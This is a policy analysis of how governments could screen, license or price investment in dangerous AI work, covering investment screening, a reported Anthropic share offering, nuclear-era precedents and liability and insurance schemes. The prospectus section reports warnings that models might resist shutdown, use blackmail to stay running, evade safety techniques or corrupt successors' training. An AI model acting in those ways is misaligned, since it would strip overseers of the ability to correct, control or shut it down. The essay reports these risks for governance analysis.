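### Screening money that comes in

Governments have more experience screening foreign investment in domestic companies. They mostly want to know who will gain control of a sensitive business or see its secrets.

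| Place | Investors covered | Deals covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign investors | Control of any American business, and smaller stakes in sensitive ones that bring a board seat, inside technical information or a say in key decisions | The President can block a deal after a review by officials |
| United Kingdom | Investors of any nationality, including British ones | Stakes above 25% in companies doing certain work in 17 sectors, including AI and synthetic biology | A government minister |
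| European Union | Investors from outside the EU | Varies by country | National governments, after hearing from the European Commission and other members |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American companies. Congress extended the committee's powers to smaller stakes in 2018. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the government had made a venture fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up that Sam Altman had also backed. CFIUS can stop an investment in an American AI company only if the investor is foreign, so an American fund could have bought the same shares without a review.

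The committee is also looking for ways to speed up reviews for foreign investors it already knows, as the US Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes. Faster reviews for these investors make sense if the danger comes from hostile investors rather than from the research itself, since a trusted ally's pension fund can also pay for a reckless experiment.

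Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closer to a general control on funding. A British pension fund would need approval before buying 30% of a British company doing the listed kinds of AI work, and a purchase without approval would have no legal effect. Britain has shown that a government can review investments in AI without stopping most of them. In the year to March 2024, the British government received 906 notifications, imposed conditions on five deals and blocked none.

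But the British law is about national security, and ministers mainly consider whether the buyer might misuse its control. A venture fund that bought 10% of an AI company would not have to notify anyone, even if its money paid for the company's largest training run.

The EU has left decisions on foreign investment to its members. A regulation that took effect in 2020 made them share information but did not require them to screen investments. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a stricter version that would require every member to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive areas, including AI.

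The EU has so far mostly gathered information on outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology outside the EU, going back to 2021, and to report fully by the end of June 2026. This was a non-binding recommendation and banned nothing. With this slower approach, officials should at least learn how much money is involved before they decide whether to restrict it.

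### What the American rules have changed

The US Treasury estimated in 2024 that up to 318 deals a year might fall under Part 850. At that rate, it would have received about 560 notices in the programme's first 21 months. It received about 100, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

The rules may have persuaded many investors to stay away from Chinese AI, which would explain some of the gap. But the Treasury had deliberately chosen a high estimate and assumed that investors would have to report every deal. Investors may not have made some of the missing deals because they would have been illegal, and may have failed to report others, as Amidi did. The number of notices alone doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

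American investment in China was also falling long before the rules began. Venture deals there involving American investors fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data reported by Reuters. At the time, China was cracking down on its own technology companies, its economy was weak, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips. In June 2023, two months before Biden signed his order, the venture firm Sequoia announced that it would split off its Chinese business. Some investors may have left because they expected a ban, so comparing investment before and after January 2025 could understate the rules' effect as well as overstate it.

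No study appears to have isolated the effect of the rules on Chinese AI companies. The Treasury conceded in the 2024 document that investors from other countries might replace Americans in banned deals. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found that American investors took part in only about 17% of investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. However, the deals with American investors tended to be large.

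DeepSeek had no American backers when it built V3. Its money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by the same founder, so a ban on American investment could not have slowed it down. Losing American investors may still hurt companies that want foreign money, because a replacement may offer the same cash but fewer contacts, though nobody has measured this effect.

The direct costs are small. The Treasury estimated that compliance would cost investors a total of $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year. The larger cost may be deals that investors needlessly avoid because they can't tell whether the rules apply. The Treasury called this cost nominal but did not estimate it. Rhodium Group reports a related worry within the Treasury that American drug companies will lose access to Chinese discoveries while European rivals keep theirs. Rhodium expects the United States to press its trading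 partners to adopt similar rules.

### What a rule based on danger would need

A government that wanted to limit dangerous AI investment at home could not copy the proposed flat ban, because that would end private investment in the whole industry. It would need a way to measure danger. The amount of computing a model uses is easy to count, and investors can ask for the figure before signing, but a limit based on it would miss dangerous models that need less. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide, but investors usually pay before there is a model to test.

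Releasing the money in stages would help. A company that raised $5 billion might receive $1 billion up front and the rest only after its latest model had passed independent tests. This would work for a frontier developer that trains a series of models, each a little more capable than the last, but it would not work well for biology, where a project may cost $100,000 and the first successful experiment may already be dangerous.

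The government would also need someone to judge each case. Under Part 850, investors decide for themselves and officials correct mistakes later, which is acceptable because an investor can sell a banned stake. But selling shares in a laboratory would not contain a virus that had already escaped from it. A rule based on danger would therefore need to require advance approval for at least the riskiest projects, as Britain does for some purchases and CFIUS does only for the deals it reviews.

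CFIUS weighs the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the American business and the likely harm to national security if someone exploits them. A similar authority for domestic investment would have to drop most of the questions about the investor and focus on the research. It would need scientists more than financial lawyers, and would do much the same work as an agency that licensed the research directly. A country with such an agency could forbid investment in unlicensed projects, and investors could check a public record of licences.

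Finally, the rule would need a legal basis other than foreign policy. The emergency powers law behind Part 850 requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, so a president could not use it against a purely American project. The COINS Act's duties apply only to investments linked to the listed countries, although the act is part of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence.

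In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to order American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but in the Treasury's rule for Chinese companies a year later it was only ten times lower. The same administration set both pairs of thresholds, which suggests that neither pair marked a known point at which a model becomes dangerous. The order only required reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

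Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to ban or license investments in American companies because of the danger those companies pose. It could probably do so under its power over commerce between the states, since raising money from investors across the country is a commercial activity. Winning the votes would be harder. The COINS Act passed as part of a large defence bill, helped by support from both parties for competing with China, and a law against funding risky American companies would not have that support.

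## Whether frontier AI developers should be allowed to sell shares to the public

Federal officials already review one kind of investment in American AI companies, the sale of shares to the public, before it goes ahead. Anthropic passed that review in November 2026 and completed the largest first share offering ever, after telling buyers that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Some critics think a developer should have to meet safety standards before it can raise money this way. Their opponents answer that a developer shut out of the public markets would raise the money privately and publish far less about its work.

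### How securities law treats a dangerous business

A company that sells shares or bonds in the United States must register the sale with the SEC unless an exemption applies. The exemption for private placements lets a company raise any amount from accredited investors, mostly institutions and people who earn more than $200,000 a year or are worth more than $1 million, not counting their home. The company only has to send the SEC a short notice soon after the first sale. Large investors ask for much more information but receive it in confidence. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 without publishing its accounts.

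A public offering requires a prospectus that discloses audited accounts, important contracts and risks that could matter to a buyer. SEC staff read drafts and ask for changes. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after the company files it, so companies usually add a sentence that postpones the date until the SEC agrees. Anthropic put this sentence on the cover of its October filing. A company that can't wait may leave it out, as the travel company Navan did when a government shutdown closed most of the SEC in October 2025.

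The SEC could stop a frontier AI developer from selling shares to the public only by showing that its registration statement was false, misleading or incomplete. It could not stop a developer for posing a chance of human extinction if the developer fully disclosed it. The Securities Act of 1933 even forbids companies from telling buyers that the SEC has approved the merits of their shares.

State regulators used to be able to block the sale of shares in their state if they judged an offering unfair to buyers. Kansas passed the first broad state securities law in 1911, and many states adopted this power, known as merit review. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators barred residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because they thought the price was too high for the company's earnings. In 1996 Congress ended merit review for shares listed on the main stock exchanges, so no state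 could have applied it to Anthropic.

A merit regulator might have objected to the Anthropic founders' control of most votes. But merit review protects buyers from a bad deal, and a share can be a good buy even if the company endangers everyone else. Officials can also badly misjudge a new technology company, as Massachusetts regulators did in 1980 when they barred the sale of Apple's initial public offering in the state because they considered it too risky.

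### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. It published the prospectus on 26 October, which gave the public 23 days to read it before the company set the share price on 18 November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and charged $83 per share, above its expected range of $70 to $78. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

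Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion including staff options. The offering raised $81.3 billion, excluding up to $12.2 billion of extra shares that the banks running it had the option to buy. The private placement with chip and cloud companies added $26 billion.

These buyers had plenty of warning. The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in the same section of Meta's filing. Anthropic's section would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

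Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, CBS News reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with hidden aims could corrupt the training of its successors. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

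*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company added another warning, saying it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Sixteen days later it sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price. Investors may have disbelieved the warnings, or believed them but expected most of the harm to fall on other people. In either case, disclosure did little to restrain the company's fundraising.

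OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also filed a confidential draft, but Altman then said it would not list in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that he called a listing this year "ill-advised" and that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $86 billion in its initial public offering in June.

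### A moratorium, then a licence

In October 2026, before Anthropic had priced its shares, an opinion article in Common Dreams called on Congress to suspend all public offerings by frontier AI developers. The new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027, would then have a hundred days to pass a law requiring a federal licence for any such offering. A licensed developer would need independent evaluation before it deployed a model, as well as insurance and compensation funds for possible victims. Officials could order it to pause training or deployment regardless of its contracts. Companies already public, such as Alphabet and Meta, would need the same licence for their frontier work.

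The article also made a smaller request that needed no new law. It asked the SEC to refuse to speed up Anthropic's registration until the company disclosed who would bear the cost of a catastrophe, what insurance existed, and whether its computing contracts allowed a safety pause without penalty. Anthropic disclosed part of this, telling investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry and that the company must pay for much of its computing even if it goes unused.

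Congress did not pass a moratorium before Anthropic sold its shares. A moratorium now would mainly affect OpenAI and smaller developers, and it would not necessarily leave them short of money. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, more than Anthropic's record offering and private placement combined.

The proposed licence has a similar gap. A developer that never sold shares to the public would not need one, so the law would give companies a reason to stay private. Congress could close the gap by requiring the licence for training a frontier model, as several proposals for regulating AI development would do. The SEC would then only have to check that a developer had its licence before letting it sell shares. Tying the licence to fundraising would still give officials some leverage, because a company that needs money has a strong reason to accept conditions. For that to work, the law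 would also have to cover private placements.

### Whether fixed commitments would punish a pause

The article raised the concern that Anthropic's computing contracts would make it unwilling to stop, even if its own safety researchers advised a pause. It relied on an early Reuters report of $518 billion in planned spending, about 80% of it payable whatever happened. The later filings support the concern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total on 2 November depended on unmet conditions or came with a right to terminate, leaving about 76% firm. Of the $69.8 billion due within a year, about 94% was firm.

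Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made few such commitments to Anthropic. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic's computing bill for the year to September 2027 rose to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share held, a six-month pause in all such work would idle roughly $23 billion of computing that Anthropic still had to pay for. The company raised about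 five times that amount in November.

It could also use much of the idle capacity. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, so a developer that stopped training could sell them more access to its existing models. That would work for a few months, but customers would gradually move to newer products if rivals kept training. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. If every developer had to pause at once, customers would have no newer products to move to, and the contracts would be much easier to bear.

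The contracts are also a weak reason to block the offering, since Anthropic had signed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth before it listed. Without the new shares, it would have owed the same payments and had less cash to make them. A shortage of cash can also make a company less safe. The economists Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that workers at American companies suffered more injuries when their employers had heavier debts or a fall in cash flow. But a developer with fresh capital can sign more contracts, which could make a later pause harder.

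The proposed power to override the contracts would deal with the problem more directly. If a developer owed nothing during an official pause, the loss would fall on the cloud companies and the lenders that financed their chips. The cloud companies would probably charge more for computing, and they would have a reason to ask how likely a pause was before building a data centre for a careless developer.

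### Whether shareholders would oppose a slowdown

The Common Dreams article argues that millions of households will have a reason to fight any slowdown once pension funds and index funds hold a developer's shares. These shareholders could do little through their votes. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical commentary, says they will have no voice at all in running Anthropic. The founders could therefore ignore a shareholder revolt, and on the day of the listing Amodei, the company's CEO, promised to do so if necessary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

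But the founders also have money at stake. They sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, worth almost $2 billion at $83 each, and still hold large stakes. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price could drive away people it needs. It is too early to tell how Anthropic will behave with public shareholders. Its delay in training its next model isn't evidence either way, because Radar Digital's coverage shows that it had disclosed a delay by late October, before it listed.

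Households can pressure politicians even if they can't outvote the founders. But many of them had a stake in AI long before November, because ordinary index funds hold Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which have invested in Anthropic. Blocking one offering would leave those households with the stakes they already have.

It is also unclear whether a diversified investor should oppose a slowdown. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, including $2 billion in Anthropic. A slowdown that halved Anthropic's share price would cost the fund $1 billion. A disaster that halved the value of everything it owned would cost $50 billion, so the slowdown would be worthwhile for the fund if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than two percentage points.

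The answer changes if much of the stock market depends on AI. If $30 billion of the fund were in companies that lost a fifth of their value in a slowdown, the fund would lose $6 billion, and the chance of disaster would have to fall by more than 12 percentage points for the slowdown to be worthwhile. The same savers might therefore support a slowdown while AI is a small part of the market but oppose one once AI is a large part. This partly supports the author's call to act quickly.

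Research on other industries offers a little evidence about how a stock market listing affects a company's conduct. In 2020 Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster of the University of Notre Dame compared American companies' greenhouse gas emissions and environmental penalties. Listed companies did worse than independent private ones, but no worse than private companies owned by investment funds. The comparison with fund-owned companies fits frontier developers better, because they had powerful outside investors long before any of them listed. It suggests that a listing changes less than critics fear. However, emissions are a routine harm, and a company may treat the risk of a rare catastrophe differently.

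Going public may also affect a developer's research. In a 2015 paper, Shai Bernstein, then an economist at Stanford, compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew, often because the market had fallen. He found that going public made a company's own inventions less influential and led many of its best inventors to leave. If the same happened at an AI developer, its progress might slow, but the people who left could start new companies and increase competition.

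### Railways, utilities and reactors

The Common Dreams article cites several laws as precedents for requiring official approval. Its history is accurate, but most of the laws had a different purpose:

| Law | What needed approval | What officials had to judge | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Act of 1920 | Railways' new shares and long-term debt | Whether the issue was in the public interest and would leave the railway able to provide its service | Congress ended the requirement in 1995 |
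| Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 | New securities of companies that controlled gas and electricity suppliers | Whether the securities suited the company's finances and earning power | Congress repealed the act in 2005 |
| Federal Power Act, as amended in 1935 | Electric utilities' new securities | Much the same as for railways | Still in force, unless a state regulates the issue |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Building and running a reactor | Whether the plant would adequately protect public health and safety | Still in force |

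These laws show that American officials can judge a share sale on more than what it discloses. Under the 1935 act on holding companies, the SEC itself could refuse an issue it considered unsound. Congress wanted to protect the public as well as the buyers. A railway or an electricity supplier was often a monopoly, and if it borrowed too much, it might neglect its service or charge its customers more.

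The officials who approved railway share sales reviewed the companies' debts and earnings, while separate laws covered the safety of brakes and boilers. A licence that made an AI company's share sale depend on the safety of its models would be new, and the SEC's accountants and lawyers could not judge that safety themselves.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 regulated the safety of reactors but placed no condition on selling shares. A private utility that wanted to finance and build a nuclear plant usually needed approval for its securities from one set of officials and a licence for the plant from another. This arrangement is closer to requiring a licence to train AI models than to a moratorium on public share offerings.

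An early nuclear case supports the worry that money already spent can sway a regulator's decision about safety. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, before it had decided whether the finished plant would be safe to run. Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961, partly because the companies were building at their own risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the company over the public. The commission later let the reactor run, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

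Douglas's reasoning supports deciding before the largest investments are made. Frontier developers have passed that point, but they could still be required to get approval before each new generation of models, as Amodei proposes.

The article also claims that licensing made the nuclear industry safer without destroying it. The industry's defenders might dispute the second claim. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Strict regulation was one cause, along with high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand.

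### What a private company can keep to itself

The best argument for letting developers sell shares to the public is that outsiders learn a lot about them when they do. Until Anthropic filed to go public, people outside the company could only guess how it divided its computing power between customers and research. The filing also disclosed the total of its commitments and included a warning about accelerating progress. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and much of what the press knows about its fundraising comes from unnamed sources.

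Independent readers used the information within days. In a detailed commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also finds that it played down the danger of extinction and would not slow down alone. His reading is hostile in places, but nobody could have reached these conclusions from a private company's press releases.

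Buyers can sue a company for a material misstatement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them, which gives its lawyers a reason to check safety claims that might go unchecked in a blog post. Listed companies must also publish regular reports, signed by executives who can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

But securities law is a clumsy way to learn about danger, because it only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company does not have to publish a worrying test result if it would not affect profits. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to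 fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

Since 1964, federal law has required some companies to publish regular reports once they have enough shareholders, even if they never list their shares on an exchange. The threshold is now generally 2,000 shareholders, but employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and a fund with thousands of investors may count as one. Congress could also require any developer that had raised, say, $5 billion to publish what a listed company does. OpenAI would then lose the privacy it gains by waiting to list, and disclosure would no longer be a reason to allow public offerings.

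### Spreading ownership on purpose

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people all over the world buy their shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them, and the companies could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

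Bostrom gives three main reasons for letting AI developers sell shares to the public. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a new institution for AGI might fail under pressure. Powerful people who owned shares would want to keep property law working, and a rival country that could buy a stake might be less inclined to race to build AGI. This approach is also close to what already exists, so governments could adopt it quickly.

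Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than a government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and almost 1 if one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

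Bostrom calls his model "very imperfect". People in poor countries would have very little influence, although governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. He also says ownership alone is not enough, because governments would still have to write and enforce the safety rules. The host government could block a product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met its standards.

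Bostrom and the Common Dreams article disagree largely about how shareholders would use their influence. Bostrom relies on a large group of owners to defend the company against seizure, while the article warns that the same group would defend it against a pause. Under Bostrom's proposal, the host government would keep the legal power to stop the work, but its voters and allies would lose money whenever it did so. He replies in part that AGI would affect shareholders in ways beyond their profits, so they might care about more than the share price. That is more plausible for a saver with a broad portfolio than for a founder whose fortune is in one company.

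The plan also conflicts with existing American policy, since CFIUS would almost certainly review a rival government's attempt to buy a fifth of Anthropic. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but Anthropic has spread its profits more widely than its votes. Seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Even if the other 49.9% were spread as widely as shares are worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all the votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.96. By Bostrom's measure, votes at Anthropic would be about as unequal as in the nationalised project that he considers less fair.

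## Making funders pay for harm through liability, insurance and taxes

If funders had to pay for all the harm their projects did to others, they would have a reason to turn down the most dangerous projects without an official having to identify them. Courts already apply this principle to ordinary accidents. A haulage company that must compensate the people its drivers injure will spend money on brakes and training. The incentive is weaker when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

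### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $50 billion and each year has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But a court can take no more than the company owns, so the company's expected liability is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, which is 5% of the expected harm.

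Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does little to deter it. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a judgment-proof company will take on too many dangerous projects and may spend too little on safety. If the developer could halve its risk by spending $40 million a year, doing so would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. The developer would refuse, because the damages it expects to pay would fall by only $25 million.

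That assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $40 million measure as reasonable care, the developer would pay for it to avoid its whole expected liability of $50 million. Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence, though the developer wouldn't pay for a $60 million measure under either rule. This counts against Aguirre's proposal of strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited systems. However, under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

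A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. In the example, full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year, and $950 million of that would pay for harm the company could otherwise leave uncompensated.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. He thought many start-ups could not, and was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI. His figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since raised several times $20 billion. But a $1 trillion claim would be close to Anthropic's value at its offering price, and its shares would be worth far less after a disaster.

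Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that a lack of assets explains much of what developers do. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He gives more weight to the race for customers and to founders' overconfidence. If he is right, even a developer that could pay for any disaster would take too much risk.

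### Charging shareholders

In the example, a disaster would leave $950 billion unpaid, and limited liability would protect the shareholders from covering it. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders should pay such shortfalls in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1% of the company would then owe $9.5 billion. If the company had a billion shares, a saver with 100 of them would owe $95,000.

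Shareholders would owe only their own fraction of the damages, even if others couldn't pay, so a buyer wouldn't need to consider the other owners' wealth. The rule would cover people injured by the company but not its banks and suppliers, who can protect themselves by contract. Investors would pay less for shares in a company they thought dangerous, making it harder for that company to raise money.

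Collecting the money would be difficult because few owners of 1% of a company could pay $9.5 billion. LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that victims would have to bring thousands of lawsuits. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that a state's courts would lack power over shareholders elsewhere, although Congress could pass a federal rule. Hansmann and Kraakman answered her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*.

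Another critic, Joseph Grundfest, argued that trading would move shares in dangerous companies to investors whom American courts can't reach. Shareholders who saw a disaster coming could also sell in time to avoid liability. To prevent this, Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability no later than the date when managers learned that claims were likely, so that shareholders couldn't escape it by selling afterwards.

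Such rules have been tried before. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and companies still sold shares there. Until the 1930s, shareholders in failed national banks could owe an extra sum up to the face value of their shares, and officials collected about half of what they demanded. A limit like that would be easier to enforce but would make shareholders cover less of the harm. If it doubled the money available in the example to $100 billion, the company and its owners would bear 10% of the risk instead of 5%.

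Companies could also rearrange their business to avoid the rule. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste companies put risky work into subsidiaries, and that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill Shell planned to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Proportional liability would reach a parent company, because it owns shares in the subsidiary, but not a drug company that paid an independent laboratory to alter a virus, because the drug company would be a customer with no shares in the laboratory.

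### Charging the people in control

LoPucki would hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares. He expects that victims would usually need only one lawsuit. This would spare small shareholders, who have no control. At Anthropic, a court would have to decide whether the seven founders or the trust that elects most of the board had control. The founders could pay only a small part of $950 billion, but they would risk everything they own.

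Directors now seldom risk having to pay damages themselves. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, lets a company exempt its directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, and companies buy insurance to cover much of what directors could still owe. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety. Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement in 2021, and the money went to Boeing.

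Congress could make directors compensate victims from their own money and forbid companies to insure directors against the loss. In the example, a director worth $100 million would then face an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk of ruin, so cautious people might refuse to join the board, leaving the seats to people who worry less about the risk.

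The threat of prison deters rich and poor directors alike. Directors of companies that run nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy can face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules. But this approach only works where safety rules exist, and the United States has few for frontier AI.

### Charging lenders

Lenders have more money than most directors and read a borrower's accounts closely. American courts held some of them liable under Superfund, a 1980 law that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the clean-up. The law exempted lenders that held property only as security and took no part in managing it, but courts read this exemption narrowly. In 1986 a federal court in Maryland held a bank liable for a dump it had taken over from a borrower. In 1990 an appeals court said that Fleet Factors, which had lent to a cloth printer, could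 be liable if it was involved enough in the printer's finances to be able to influence how the printer handled waste, even if it had never done so.

Many banks responded by refusing some loans. In a 1991 survey by the American Bankers Association, more than 60% of community banks said they had turned down loans for fear of environmental liability, and almost half had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. The association was lobbying for a change in the law, so it had a reason to publicise such figures. In 1996 Congress narrowed the rule. A lender is now generally liable only if it actually takes part in management, and it can seize a polluted property without becoming liable if it tries to sell the property reasonably soon.

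A similar rule for AI could apply to lenders such as Broadcom. But the 1990 decision gave lenders a reason not to watch their borrowers closely, and the 1996 law still gives them a reason to stay out of safety decisions. Congress could avoid this by basing liability on the size of the loan. Even then, lender liability can make accidents more likely, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995. Lenders charge more interest to cover the risk, which leaves owners with less to lose if the company fails.

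Congress could also require failed companies to pay injured people before secured lenders. Secured lenders now have first claim on the property that backs their loans, and injured people share what is left with other creditors. If lenders had secured claims on $30 billion of the developer's $50 billion in assets, the victims would get at most $20 billion. Paying victims first would raise that maximum to $50 billion, and no lender could lose more than its loan.

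### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

A government could bar a company from starting dangerous work until it had enough money to pay for an accident. If the developer in the example had to hold $200 billion, it would bear 20% of the risk. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule can also keep out people with few assets whose work would be worthwhile. A $200 billion minimum would leave frontier AI to a few very large companies, and a $10 million minimum would rule out many small biology companies.

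Compulsory insurance is easier on small companies, because they pay a premium instead of raising the whole sum. Shavell finds that it tends to encourage care if insurers can see how careful a company is, and to weaken the incentive to take care if they can't. An insurer can check a laboratory's air filters much more easily than it can check an AI model for hidden aims.

The best-known American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes reactor owners responsible for all damages to the public from a nuclear accident. Congress has extended it to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how an accident's costs would be divided:

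| Part of the damages | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

The private insurance is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. Each owner would help pay for an accident at anyone else's plant, so all of them have a reason to care about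 safety across the industry.

No accident has yet used up the first layer. The largest payout was about $71 million, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion. Owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors. Critics call this limit a subsidy, and supporters answer that it guarantees victims a source of compensation. The NRC says the limit encouraged private investment in nuclear power, so copying the act for AI might increase funding for dangerous work.

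An AI pool would also have far fewer members. If six developers each promised $20 billion, they would cover 12% of the damage in the example. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Such disputes are less likely with reactors because instruments can detect radiation.

Trout would require developers to carry insurance only for catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would forbid a developer to set up an insurer that covers only that developer, because the developer would then be paying claims with its own money.

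### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers cover AI without having decided to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, falls under ordinary insurance policies that don't mention AI. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, and some have begun to exclude it.

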